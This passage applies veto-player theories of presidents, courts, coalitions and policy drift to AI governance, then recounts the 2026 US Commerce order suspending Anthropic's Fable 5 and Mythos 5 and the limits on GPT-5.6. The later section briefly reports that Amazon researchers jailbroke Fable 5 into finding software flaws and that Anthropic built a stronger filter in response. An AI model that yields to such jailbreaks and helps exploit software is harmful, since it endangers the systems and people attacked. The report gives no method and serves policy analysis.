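*Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) applies similar reasoning to American presidents, who can make law through executive orders and other instruments without asking Congress. Presidents have used this power to buy Louisiana, free slaves, intern Japanese Americans and desegregate the armed forces. Once a president has acted, Congress has to pass a law to restore the previous status quo.

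A numerical example illustrates their model. Suppose policy is at 2, the median member of Congress wants 4, and the president wants 9. The member whose vote decides whether Congress can override a veto wants 6. If only Congress can propose, it passes 4, and the president accepts because 4 is closer to 9 than 2 is. If the president can act alone, the president's best choice is 6. Congress would like to return to 4, but the president would veto the bill, and enough members would vote to sustain the veto.

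The president cannot go straight to 9, because the deciding member would then accept anything from 3 to 9, and Congress could override the veto and restore 4. Moe and Howell therefore expect presidents to act with some moderation, as the operator in the AI example does when it stops at 7.

They think the model still understates presidential power, because it treats Congress as better organised than it is. A bill to reverse the president must pass subcommittees, committees and both chambers, while its opponents need to win at only one of those points. Members of Congress also care more about their own constituents than about the power of Congress as a whole. A member who likes the effect of an order has little reason to oppose it just because the president has taken over Congress's job. Similarly, a government department that benefits from an AI operator's expansion might not object that the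 operator failed to consult it.

Moe and Howell trace much of the president's power to gaps in the Constitution. For example, it makes the president commander-in-chief but does not settle whether the president may send troops abroad without a declaration of war. Congress can try to fill such gaps with detailed laws, but the president can veto them and will bargain for discretion. Officials under the president also know more than Congress about how government works in practice. An AI operator may have similar advantages where no law or contract covers a new use, since it knows the system best and can start the use before others have agreed on a rule. Unlike a president, however, it usually has no formal veto over legislation.

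Courts can stop a president, and Moe and Howell consider them a greater threat than Congress because nine justices can act together more easily than hundreds of legislators. But presidents nominate the justices, and the courts rely on the executive to enforce their rulings, so Moe and Howell expect judges to side with presidents most of the time. A reviewer that depends on the operator for its appointment, or for access to the AI system, might be similarly reluctant to rule against it.

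### Drift, when the rule stays still and the world moves

A veto over use is less secure than the worked example suggests, because the effect of a permission can change even if its wording does not. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) calls this drift, which he defines as a change in a policy's operation or effect without a significant change in its structure. It usually happens because social conditions change in ways lawmakers do not control.

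Hacker's main example is an American pensions law of 1974. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Insurers ran most plans then and spread medical risks across many firms. Employers rushed to finance their own plans, which let them avoid both the regulation and much of the risk sharing. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily. Hacker argues that opponents of a policy can change it greatly by blocking updates, without winning a vote to repeal it.

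Drift is one of four kinds of change in Hacker's scheme. Which kind he expects depends on how hard it is for the people who run a policy to redirect it from inside, and how hard the political system makes it to change the policy formally. If both are hard, he expects drift. If only formal change is hard, he expects conversion, in which people use the existing policy for new purposes. If only redirection is hard, reformers tend to add new policies on top of the old one, which he calls layering. If neither is hard, they revise or abolish the policy. Hacker cites Tsebelis on the obstacles to formal change, so veto players help explain why a rule stays the same while its effects change.

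Hacker wrote about the welfare state, but the idea also applies to AI. Suppose both reviewers permit an AI model to help a company's programmers, and the permission also covers updates. The first version suggests lines of code, but a later version writes whole programs and runs them unattended. The operator has kept to the permission, but the level of use may have risen from 4 to 6.5. Both reviewers must now agree to narrow the permission, and the reviewer at 7 will refuse. Nobody has changed the rule, but because of drift, the veto that could once have blocked the operator's use of AI now blocks attempts to correct it.

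Fast progress makes this problem worse because reviewers need time to reach agreement. Suppose use starts at 4, both reviewers want a reduction only once it passes 7, and they then take a year to agree on one. If use drifts upward by 1 unit a year, it passes 7 after three years and reaches 8 by the time they agree. If it drifts upward by 3 units a year, it passes 7 after one year and reaches 10, the top of the scale, by the time they agree. The figures are invented, but AI models gain new abilities much faster than legislatures usually revise laws. A permission that expires, or that covers only one version of a model, would limit drift by making the operator ask again.

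Drift can also work against an operator. A rule that requires a person to check every output becomes more burdensome as the system produces more. A reviewer who wants the system used less can then block any attempt to relax the rule. Hacker also notes that drift may be inadvertent, so an outdated AI rule is not enough to show that somebody kept it outdated on purpose. Better evidence would be a proposal to update the rule and an identifiable group that blocked it.

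### Where an AI operator differs from a court or a president

A court needs little from lawmakers to issue its next ruling, but an operator may need chips, electricity and hosting to keep a system running. Moe and Howell describe a similar limit on presidents. If a presidential order needs new money, the president has to persuade Congress to act, not just prevent it from reversing the order. Moe and Howell do not consider this limit crippling, because presidents can often use money they already have or include the request in a large spending bill.

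The same distinction probably matters for AI. An operator that already has enough chips can keep use at 6.5 while its reviewers argue. An operator that must rent more capacity to go from 4 to 6.5 first needs a cloud company's agreement, even if the law lets it act freely. Legal vetoes may therefore block correction while suppliers can block use, at least until the operator finds a substitute.

The European case also suggests that deadlock offers little to an AI company that needs a new law before it can operate, such as one allowing an AI system to prescribe medicines. It offers much more to a company whose product is already legal. Tsebelis and Garrett point out that deadlock before 1987 gave the Commission wide freedom in applying laws but few laws to apply. The Court was better off because it could interpret the founding treaty.

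Reviewers may also bargain instead of accepting or refusing. Cameron and McCarty treat bargaining under the threat of a veto as very common, including between subordinates and their superiors. In the AI example, the reviewer at 3 could offer the reviewer at 7 something in return for agreeing to cut use from 6.5 to 5. The cut would move use 1.5 units closer to the first reviewer's ideal point and 1.5 units further from the second's. If both value each unit equally, the first reviewer cannot offer enough to make the deal worthwhile for both. The deal becomes possible if the first reviewer cares more, perhaps because it would be liable for any harm. But the operator also loses from the cut and could offer the second reviewer something to refuse, so bargaining may protect the operator too.

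Retaliation is harder to include in the model. Tsebelis and Garrett think the European Court avoids some matters that governments consider central to their sovereignty because it fears the governments would sharply reduce its powers. Governments can also disobey a ruling. Similarly, if an operator exploits its reviewers' disagreement today, they may agree on a stricter rule for its next system. This threat is weaker if the current system makes the operator rich or indispensable before the reviewers can impose that rule.

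In the worked example, a sole reviewer at 3 holds use down, but a sole reviewer at 9 would not object to 6.5 and might press for more, so one reviewer is not always better than two. A sole reviewer could also favour one company over another or demand something for itself, and nobody else could overrule it. Giving one body complete control over an operator moves power to that body, which may be a government that wants to use the system itself.

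Rule designers can set a different number of veto players for each kind of decision. Tsebelis's example is American monetary policy, which an independent agency decides without the three-way agreement that ordinary laws need. An AI rule could similarly require several reviewers to approve an expansion of use but let any one of them order a temporary return to the previous level. Disagreement among reviewers would then not protect an operator that had expanded without permission. Each reviewer could still stop useful work for bad reasons, so the rule would have to specify how long a temporary order lasts and who can end it. If ending it required every reviewer's agreement, one reviewer could make it permanent.

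## What studies of governments found about veto players

Political scientists have tested veto-player theory mainly on the laws, taxes and budgets of wealthy democracies. Governments suit such tests because a constitution usually specifies who must agree, and the laws are on the public record. The tests generally support the theory when each player's agreement is actually needed, but when some players can be bypassed, disagreement among the players has little visible effect.

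### Labour laws, taxes and budgets

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999) counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically produced fewer of them, while governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors produced more.

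The effect was small. According to Ganghof, the most ideologically diverse government passed about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. Much of the result came from four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which had more time to pass laws because they were in office for so long. Without those four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

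Tax reform allowed a different kind of test because many governments faced the same shock at once. After the United States cut its income tax rates in 1986, other rich countries came under pressure to follow or lose investment. Hallerberg and Basinger (1996), in *Why Did All but Two OECD Countries Initiate Tax Reform*, compared changes in the corporate rate and the top personal rate up to 1990 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found smaller reforms where more players had to approve them, because anyone who wanted deep cuts had to compromise.

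Ganghof doubts that vetoes explain the pattern. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to those of Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in Britain, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Tsebelis took this as evidence that single-party governments adapt easily. Ganghof argues that these left-wing parties wanted the cuts because finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would do. If the shock changed minds across countries, it probably also brought the parties within each country closer together, so the number of vetoes would hardly matter. Australia's large cuts went through even though the Senate was an additional veto player. In later work, Ganghof judged the evidence on domestic causes of tax cuts far from conclusive.

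A serious accident could have a similar effect on AI policy. Companies and officials who had disagreed for years might suddenly want the same rule, and an earlier count of veto players would then be a poor guide to what happened next.

Budgets make the status quo easier to identify, since last year's spending is a natural baseline. Tsebelis describes a study in which Kathleen Bawn sorted items in the German budget into those the Social Democrats favoured and those the Christian Democrats favoured. When the Social Democrats joined a coalition with the Christian Democrats in 1966, spending on Social Democratic items rose significantly. In 1969 they became the senior partner in a new coalition with the smaller Free Democrats, yet spending on those items stayed level. Bawn attributes this to the Free Democrats' wish to reduce spending. The Social Democrats had gained power overall, but they now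 needed the consent of a partner who disagreed with them on spending.

Studies of deficits and inflation help distinguish veto-player theory from a rival explanation. Tsebelis expects more veto players to preserve whatever pattern a country already has. The rival explanation predicts that more players will mean larger deficits, because each party in a coalition wants money for its own supporters and none has enough reason to hold the total down. Robert Franzese's work on rich countries fits Tsebelis's prediction. Countries with many veto players kept high deficits if their debts were high, like Italy, and low deficits if their debts were low, like Switzerland. Single-party governments moved in either direction. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern in inflation across 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Federal structures, which add veto players, were associated with persistently low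 inflation in advanced economies and persistently high inflation in developing ones.

### When every party is needed

The largest of these tests produced mixed results for the theory. For *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017), Angelova, Bäck and colleagues gathered about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms from 13 countries between roughly 1985 and 2005. Their assistants read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the OECD and recorded each concrete measure separately. The researchers used election manifestos to place the governing parties on a left–right scale and measured the distance between the two most extreme parties in each government.

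Across all governments, that distance had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. The result changed when Angelova and colleagues separated the governments by type. A minimal winning cabinet needs every one of its parties to keep its majority, while an oversized cabinet has at least one party more than it needs. A minority cabinet needs votes from outside even when its own parties agree.

The average country in the data introduced 17.7 reforms a year. The table shows the estimated change in that number, with the range of values that are plausible given the data.

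| Factor | Change in reforms per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | +3.4 | 1.1 to 5.7 |
| Very high unemployment | +3.3 | 0.1 to 6.4 |
| One unit more distance from previous governments | +1.9 | 0.7 to 3.1 |
| One unit more distance between coalition parties, minimal winning cabinets | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| One unit more distance between coalition parties, other cabinets | +0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 |

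Among minimal winning cabinets, the predicted number of reforms falls substantially, from about 21 a year for the most united to about 14 for the most divided, but even the most divided kept changing policy. The figures for recessions also suggest that pressure to act matters at least as much as the obstacles.

Tsebelis counted coalition parties as veto players even when their votes were unnecessary, because ignoring a partner is politically damaging and the partner might resign. The political scientist Kaare Strøm disagreed about these surplus parties, arguing that a small party on the edge of the coalition has few other ways into office, so its threat to resign is not very credible, and that the government would survive its departure anyway. The results favour Strøm, and so do Tsebelis's own labour-law data. The effect in those data was statistically significant only for minimal winning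 cabinets, though they covered just 75 laws.

In minority governments, some of the real veto players sit outside the cabinet. Angelova and colleagues report that Curini and Zucchini improved the theory's predictions considerably by counting the opposition parties that supported such governments. An analyst can therefore err by including players whom others can bypass, or by leaving out players who have no official role in the decision.

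Other tests of the theory on lawmaking have had mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) studied labour-market reforms in industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limit how far ministers can move policy towards their own party's goals. *No Irish Need Apply* (2010) found that Irish laws passed between 1949 and 2000 fit the theory poorly, partly because of peculiarities in Ireland's parties and institutions. Bernhard Boockmann found no support for the theory in the decisions of 17 industrialised democracies on whether to ratify 52 international labour conventions.

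### Divided government in the United States

Evidence from the United States was an early problem for the theory. Government is divided when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress. Veto-player theory seems to predict fewer major laws at such times, because the players are further apart. But in *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew found that between 1946 and 1990 an average two-year Congress passed almost as many major laws under divided government (11.7) as under unified government (12.8). According to Edwards, Barrett and Peake, Mayhew concluded that divided government does not contribute to gridlock.

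Tsebelis replied that the Senate filibuster meant Mayhew had compared two kinds of divided government. The three-fifths rule for ending a filibuster dates from 1975, and he observed that the minority party had never held fewer than 40 seats after 1979. A major bill therefore needed some support from both parties even when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and a president was unlikely to veto such a bill. If he is right, the theory should predict Mayhew's finding once the Senate minority party is counted as a veto player.

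The reply is plausible, but it came after the finding, and it fits the later part of Mayhew's period best. Howell, Adler and colleagues also questioned the finding itself in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*. They sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four levels of importance, and they argue that Mayhew hid the effect of divided government by combining series of laws that behaved differently over time. With methods suited to such data, they found that divided government reduces the number of landmark laws.

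*Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (2017) found a similar pattern over a longer period, covering Congress from 1789 to 2010. Unified party control was associated with one additional significant act per Congress in the nineteenth century and four in the twentieth. But party control could not explain the broad rises and falls in lawmaking, so other causes must have mattered more.

Party control is also a crude measure of disagreement, because the distance between two parties can change from one decade to the next. *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock* (Jones 2001) studied major proposals considered between 1975 and 1998 and found that gridlock depends on how polarised the parties are, in combination with how they divide the seats. This is closer to Tsebelis's model, in which the distance between players matters more than their number. Studying proposals rather than counting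 laws also helps distinguish a Congress that blocked bills from one in which nobody wanted more laws.

Scholars disagree about whether gridlock lasts. Binder (2016) contrasts Mayhew's later argument that the American system tends to correct itself with Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein's view that the Republican Party has kept the legislative process from working properly. Even if Mayhew is right, a correction that takes several elections would be slow compared with AI development.

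### Measuring what a veto player wants

Most of these studies place parties on a general left-right scale. Ganghof objects that such a scale does not show which law a party would choose. People may want the same outcome and still prefer different policies, because they face different constraints or disagree about what a policy will do.

His example is German tax law. The parties and the constitutional court both accept the principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the parties must weigh that principle against revenue, votes and economic efficiency, so they almost always want exceptions. The court must consider what is legally defensible and may insist on equal treatment. An analyst who measured only their commitment to the principle would conclude that the court added no constraint beyond the parties' own, when it had in fact become a crucial veto player.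 An analyst could easily make the same mistake with AI, where a developer and a regulator may both want safe systems but disagree about every specific test.

Ganghof thinks that if Tsebelis's labour-law study had found no effect, readers would have blamed the rough measure of party positions and kept the theory, so the positive result does little to confirm it. He suggests treating the theory as a coherent framework that yields testable claims only when combined with further assumptions about what the players want. Angelova and colleagues improved on the older data by letting party positions change from one election to the next, but they still relied on one broad scale.

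Ganghof also questions whether different veto players have equal effects. Researchers have built many indices that count veto players, some including two types and others ten. Since these indices rank countries differently, at least one is likely to match almost any outcome by chance. One index, used to explain the size of welfare states, gave double weight to strong federalism and strong second chambers. Ganghof found no clear theoretical reason for this, and the extra weight raised the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best supported the argument.

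Some players refuse more readily than others even when their policy preferences are the same. Ganghof describes this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is 1, because a player accepts any improvement. An opposition party might have a ratio of 0.6 because helping the government succeed could lose it votes. If its ideal point is 5 units from the status quo, it will refuse any proposal more than 3 units from that point, including many that it would prefer to the status quo.

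In *Government Status and Legislative Behaviour*, Ganghof and Bräuninger developed this idea by comparing Australia, Denmark, Finland and Germany. Their model implies that governing parties are the most accommodating and opposition parties the least. But small parties that held the balance of power in the Australian Senate did not behave like rivals, because they had no prospect of governing and so had little to gain from making the government fail. By analogy, a direct competitor with a veto over an AI project would probably be harder to satisfy than a supplier with the same technical concerns, because the competitor might profit from the project's failure.

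### Do vetoes restrain people in power?

Studies of lawmaking measure whether vetoes slow change, not whether they prevent abuse. Some cross-national evidence suggests that vetoes can prevent abuse. In a study of 35 emerging democracies, those with several veto players had a stronger rule of law. The proposed explanation is that officials find it harder to collude in taking bribes when more of them must agree, so they have more reason to support laws against corruption. However, presidential systems had a weaker rule of law than parliamentary ones regardless of the number of veto players. The link between veto players and the rule of law is also a correlation, and causation could run the other way, since a formal veto may work only where officials already obey the law.

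Witold Henisz built a widely used index of political constraints, which in effect measures how many veto players a government really faces, and found that countries with more constraints had faster economic growth. He reasoned that constraints limit the frequent and arbitrary changes in taxes or regulation that discourage private investment. He also recognised that the same constraints could stop a government from responding to a shock or correcting a mistake.

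More veto players can make reform easier if the main obstacle is a private interest that buys political protection. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) cites Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky's argument that groups profiting from an inefficient policy must lobby or bribe more people when there are more veto players. Joel Hellman's research on post-communist economies, which Ganghof reviews, similarly found more substantial policy change where more parties shared government. In these cases, outside groups defended the status quo, and it mattered how many officials they had to win over. The usual prediction assumes that the veto players themselves defend the status quo.

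Deadlock among elected politicians also seems to shift power to people they do not directly control. In Tsebelis's summary, Nicos Alivizatos found the most active judges in countries with many veto players. Susanne Lohmann found that the German central bank became more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two chambers of parliament. Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett found that the European Court of Justice became less active after governments gave up their individual vetoes. These findings support the prediction that divided overseers protect whoever can act without them. But they concern judges and central bankers, who have much more legal independence than ordinary officials or private companies.

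Deadlock may also weaken the government itself. Paul Warwick found that coalitions in parliamentary democracies fell sooner when their parties were ideologically further apart. Tsebelis suspects that in presidential systems, where the legislature cannot simply replace the government, failing to respond to a shock may endanger the whole regime. If he is right, vetoes that normally protect a constitution could make it more fragile in a crisis.

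### Whether stable policy must be slow to adapt

Tsebelis treats a government's ability to commit itself and its inability to respond as the same thing. Tommasi and colleagues, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, disagree. They argue that Chile's policy has been both more credible than Argentina's and quicker to adjust when circumstances changed or earlier policies failed.

They then looked for the trade-off across countries, after allowing for income, region and the origins of each legal system. Countries with more stable policies were no less adaptable, and neither were countries that scored higher on Henisz's index. In related work, the same researchers found that higher scores went with both more stability and more adaptability.

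The disagreement is partly about what "policy stability" means. Tsebelis calls policy stable when significant change is difficult, whatever the reason for the change. Tommasi and colleagues call a policy stable if it changes only in response to economic shocks, and not, for example, because a new party takes office. A government can therefore be stable in their sense and still change a policy quickly after a shock. Their data also have a weakness, because the measures come largely from surveys of business people and experts, who may give a well-run country high marks for everything.

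Their theoretical argument does not depend on those surveys. Tsebelis's model covers a single decision, whereas politicians deal with one another repeatedly. In one of the bank paper's models, players who expect to lose power may write a policy into a constitution or treaty so that their successors cannot change it. That protects the policy from opponents but also prevents useful adjustments. If more players have a veto in every period, each current player is more likely to have a veto later and has less reason to make the policy permanent.

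In the other model, players can keep an efficient bargain, or one of them can propose breaking it for a quick gain. Every veto player must consent to the breach, so the proposer has to share the gain. To illustrate the paper's reasoning with invented numbers, suppose breaking the bargain yields 12 units, each other veto player demands 3 for its consent, and keeping the bargain is worth 5 to the proposer. The proposer would break the bargain if there were two veto players, because it would keep 9 units, but not if there were four, because it would keep only 3. Cooperation is also easier when players are patient and share more interests, and harder when there are more players in total, including those without a veto at the time.

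AI companies deal with one another repeatedly, so this second model may describe them better than a model of a single vote does. A chip maker that expects to supply a developer for ten years has reason to accept a small loss today in return for cooperation later. It has little reason to do so if it expects the developer to switch to another supplier next year.

### From constitutions to supply chains

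The findings apply most directly to governments' own decisions about AI. An AI bill goes through the same chambers and coalitions as a labour law or a budget, and the same disagreements can delay it. The European results suggest that divided coalitions will still pass some reforms, but fewer, and that a crisis may overcome much of the resistance.

These findings carry over less easily to companies because constitutions keep a government's list of veto players fairly constant. Tsebelis notes that Britain always has one veto player and the United States always has three, even though the players' positions change. Constitutions can be changed too. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, examined 21 democracies from 1955 to 2015 to learn when an institution with a veto can be influential without provoking pressure for its own reform. But abolishing a second chamber is rare and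 difficult, while companies routinely change suppliers.

Most AI suppliers are therefore more like the surplus party in an oversized coalition than like the US Senate. The government can lose that party and keep its majority, just as a developer with several cloud contracts may be able to lose one and keep enough capacity. Angelova and colleagues found no reliable effect of disagreement in cabinets that include such parties. A supplier with no substitute is more like a party in a minimal winning cabinet, at least until a competitor appears.

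A law normally binds everyone in its territory, including those who voted against it, but an agreement among four AI developers binds only those four. A fifth company can enter the market and offer what they have agreed to withhold, so each developer's veto over the agreement may give it no control over the market.

Companies can pay one another for consent, so the distance between their stated positions would also predict deadlock less well than it does for parties. Parties publish manifestos and parliaments publish votes, but companies leave less evidence because supply contracts are usually confidential and a refusal may never become public. A statistical test for AI would need a record of what each operator wanted to do, which supplier or employee refused, and how long the operator took to find a replacement.

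## Governments that halted or limited access to AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone that night. The order lasted eighteen days. Refusals in the AI industry often stay private, but this one is documented in letters, company statements and testimony to Congress. President Trump had signed an executive order making government review of new models voluntary only ten days before the Commerce order.

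### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

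In a letter quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that, until further notice, it needed a licence to export the models or let any foreign national use them. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the restriction on foreign users shut out everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that many businesses build such models into their own software, so a foreign employee may use one without logging in to Claude.

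The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce had fairly often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but had never issued one this broad. An export-control expert in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) says that Commerce had never used the power it cited, which concerns emerging technologies.

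Other specialists doubted that the power applied at all. Customers use Claude over the internet and never receive a copy of the model, and these specialists told Reuters that the export regulations do not control that kind of remote access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the objection remained unresolved.

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the order, an administration official said that another company had found a way around the safeguards, that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that Commerce sent the letter when Anthropic did not. The official expected the models to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own computer systems.

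The other company was Amazon, one of the cloud providers through which Anthropic sells its models. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that no model on the market resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's later tests supported part of this, as several weaker models, including one from China, found the same flaws. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and Commerce kept its reasons largely private,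 so outsiders had little chance to compare the company's case with the government's.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it for deployment. If that is right, Anthropic got an approval that no law required and lost it within three days. An informal approval does not bind the official who gives it, so it protects a developer much less than a licence would.

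### How the order ended

The Commerce Department eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the licence terms. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

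By then Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help. The company reports that the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also rejects harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they judged both extraordinarily strong.

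Lutnick wrote in his final letter, as quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address the models' security risks proactively. Anthropic also publicly committed to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this was already under way, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so not all of it resulted from the order.

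Anthropic had good reason to accept such terms because, as with the expiring permit in the formal model, the default was bad for it. Its two best products would stay unavailable until the two sides agreed, and it had just filed confidentially to go public. Commerce would lose much less from a few more weeks of delay.

Ending the order required Lutnick to sign and Anthropic to accept the conditions. Neither Congress nor a court had to approve the settlement. Many others supplied evidence or pressure but did not have to agree. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day in the first few days, and Amazon helped review the evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the restrictions.

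Amazon does not fit easily into veto-player theory. It had no legal power to stop Fable 5, but its researchers' report set off the order. An actor that can bring evidence to a veto player may therefore matter more than one that has a veto but never uses it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, would not confirm this at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call.

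### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June relies on voluntary cooperation. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to the privacy association IAPP, the earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the final order cut this to 30.

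Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies first develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

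The 30 days run before the release to partners, so ordinary users could wait longer. The designation determines which models the government would like to see early, but a developer that ignores it breaks no rule in the order and faces no penalty under it.

The text names many agencies, but the NSA director only has to consult the other officials before designating a model and may overrule all of them. In Tsebelis's terms, they are therefore not separate veto players over that decision. Even if they were, most of them serve the same president, so few would probably matter under his absorption rule, which discounts veto players whose preferences add no further constraint.

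Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. Developers in Europe can read the criteria and argue about how they apply to their models, while those in the United States must ask the government, which shares its assessments "as appropriate". Publishing a test of hacking ability might help attackers or let developers train their models to score just below the threshold, but keeping it secret makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the government treats similar models alike.

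Under a clause that became important within days, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models. But the clause does not forbid officials from requiring a licence under another law, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick could therefore demand that Anthropic obtain a licence under the export-control act without contradicting the text, although the demand fits badly with the order's voluntary approach. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government for failing to follow it.

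The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several weaknesses in the voluntary design. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would also be a target for hackers.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

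Two White House offices asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners, but did not order it to do so, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5.

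Accounts of who chose the partners differ. In a public statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, with 20 partners at first. Officials had a veto over every early customer if they approved each name, but OpenAI still made the choice if it only shared a list.

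OpenAI cooperated but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the limits on GPT-5.6 were ending, and OpenAI planned the general release for the next day. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

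The denial is probably legally accurate for GPT-5.6, since no reported order obliged OpenAI to wait. It is harder to accept as an account of how OpenAI saw its choices. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. A rival had lost its two newest products in one evening two weeks earlier, and Altman's reasoning makes most sense if he expected a release to take longer without the government's goodwill.

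Kessler nearly stated the threat outright at the July hearing. Ami Bera, a Democratic representative from California, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order. In Ganghof's terms, the government had no formal veto over GPT-5.6 but may well have had an effective one, because it had just shown that it would act against a developer that refused a request.

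OpenAI may also have complied because it shared the government's concern or wanted good relations with it, and its compliance would look the same in each case. The episode therefore shows only that OpenAI acted as if it needed the government's agreement, not what would have happened if it had gone ahead without it.

### Who chooses the first users

The government soon began to influence who got early access to a model, as well as when it was released. Before the summer, Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing and OpenAI chose those of Daybreak, its own cybersecurity programme. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. ChinaTechNews' version of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites one person familiar with the matter as saying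 that future releases of this kind will need explicit government approval of each partner.

The report links the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration launched that week to find and fix software flaws with private companies. The June order included such a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs, but it does not mention granting access to models. The White House again replied that it approves no releases and that all cooperation is voluntary.

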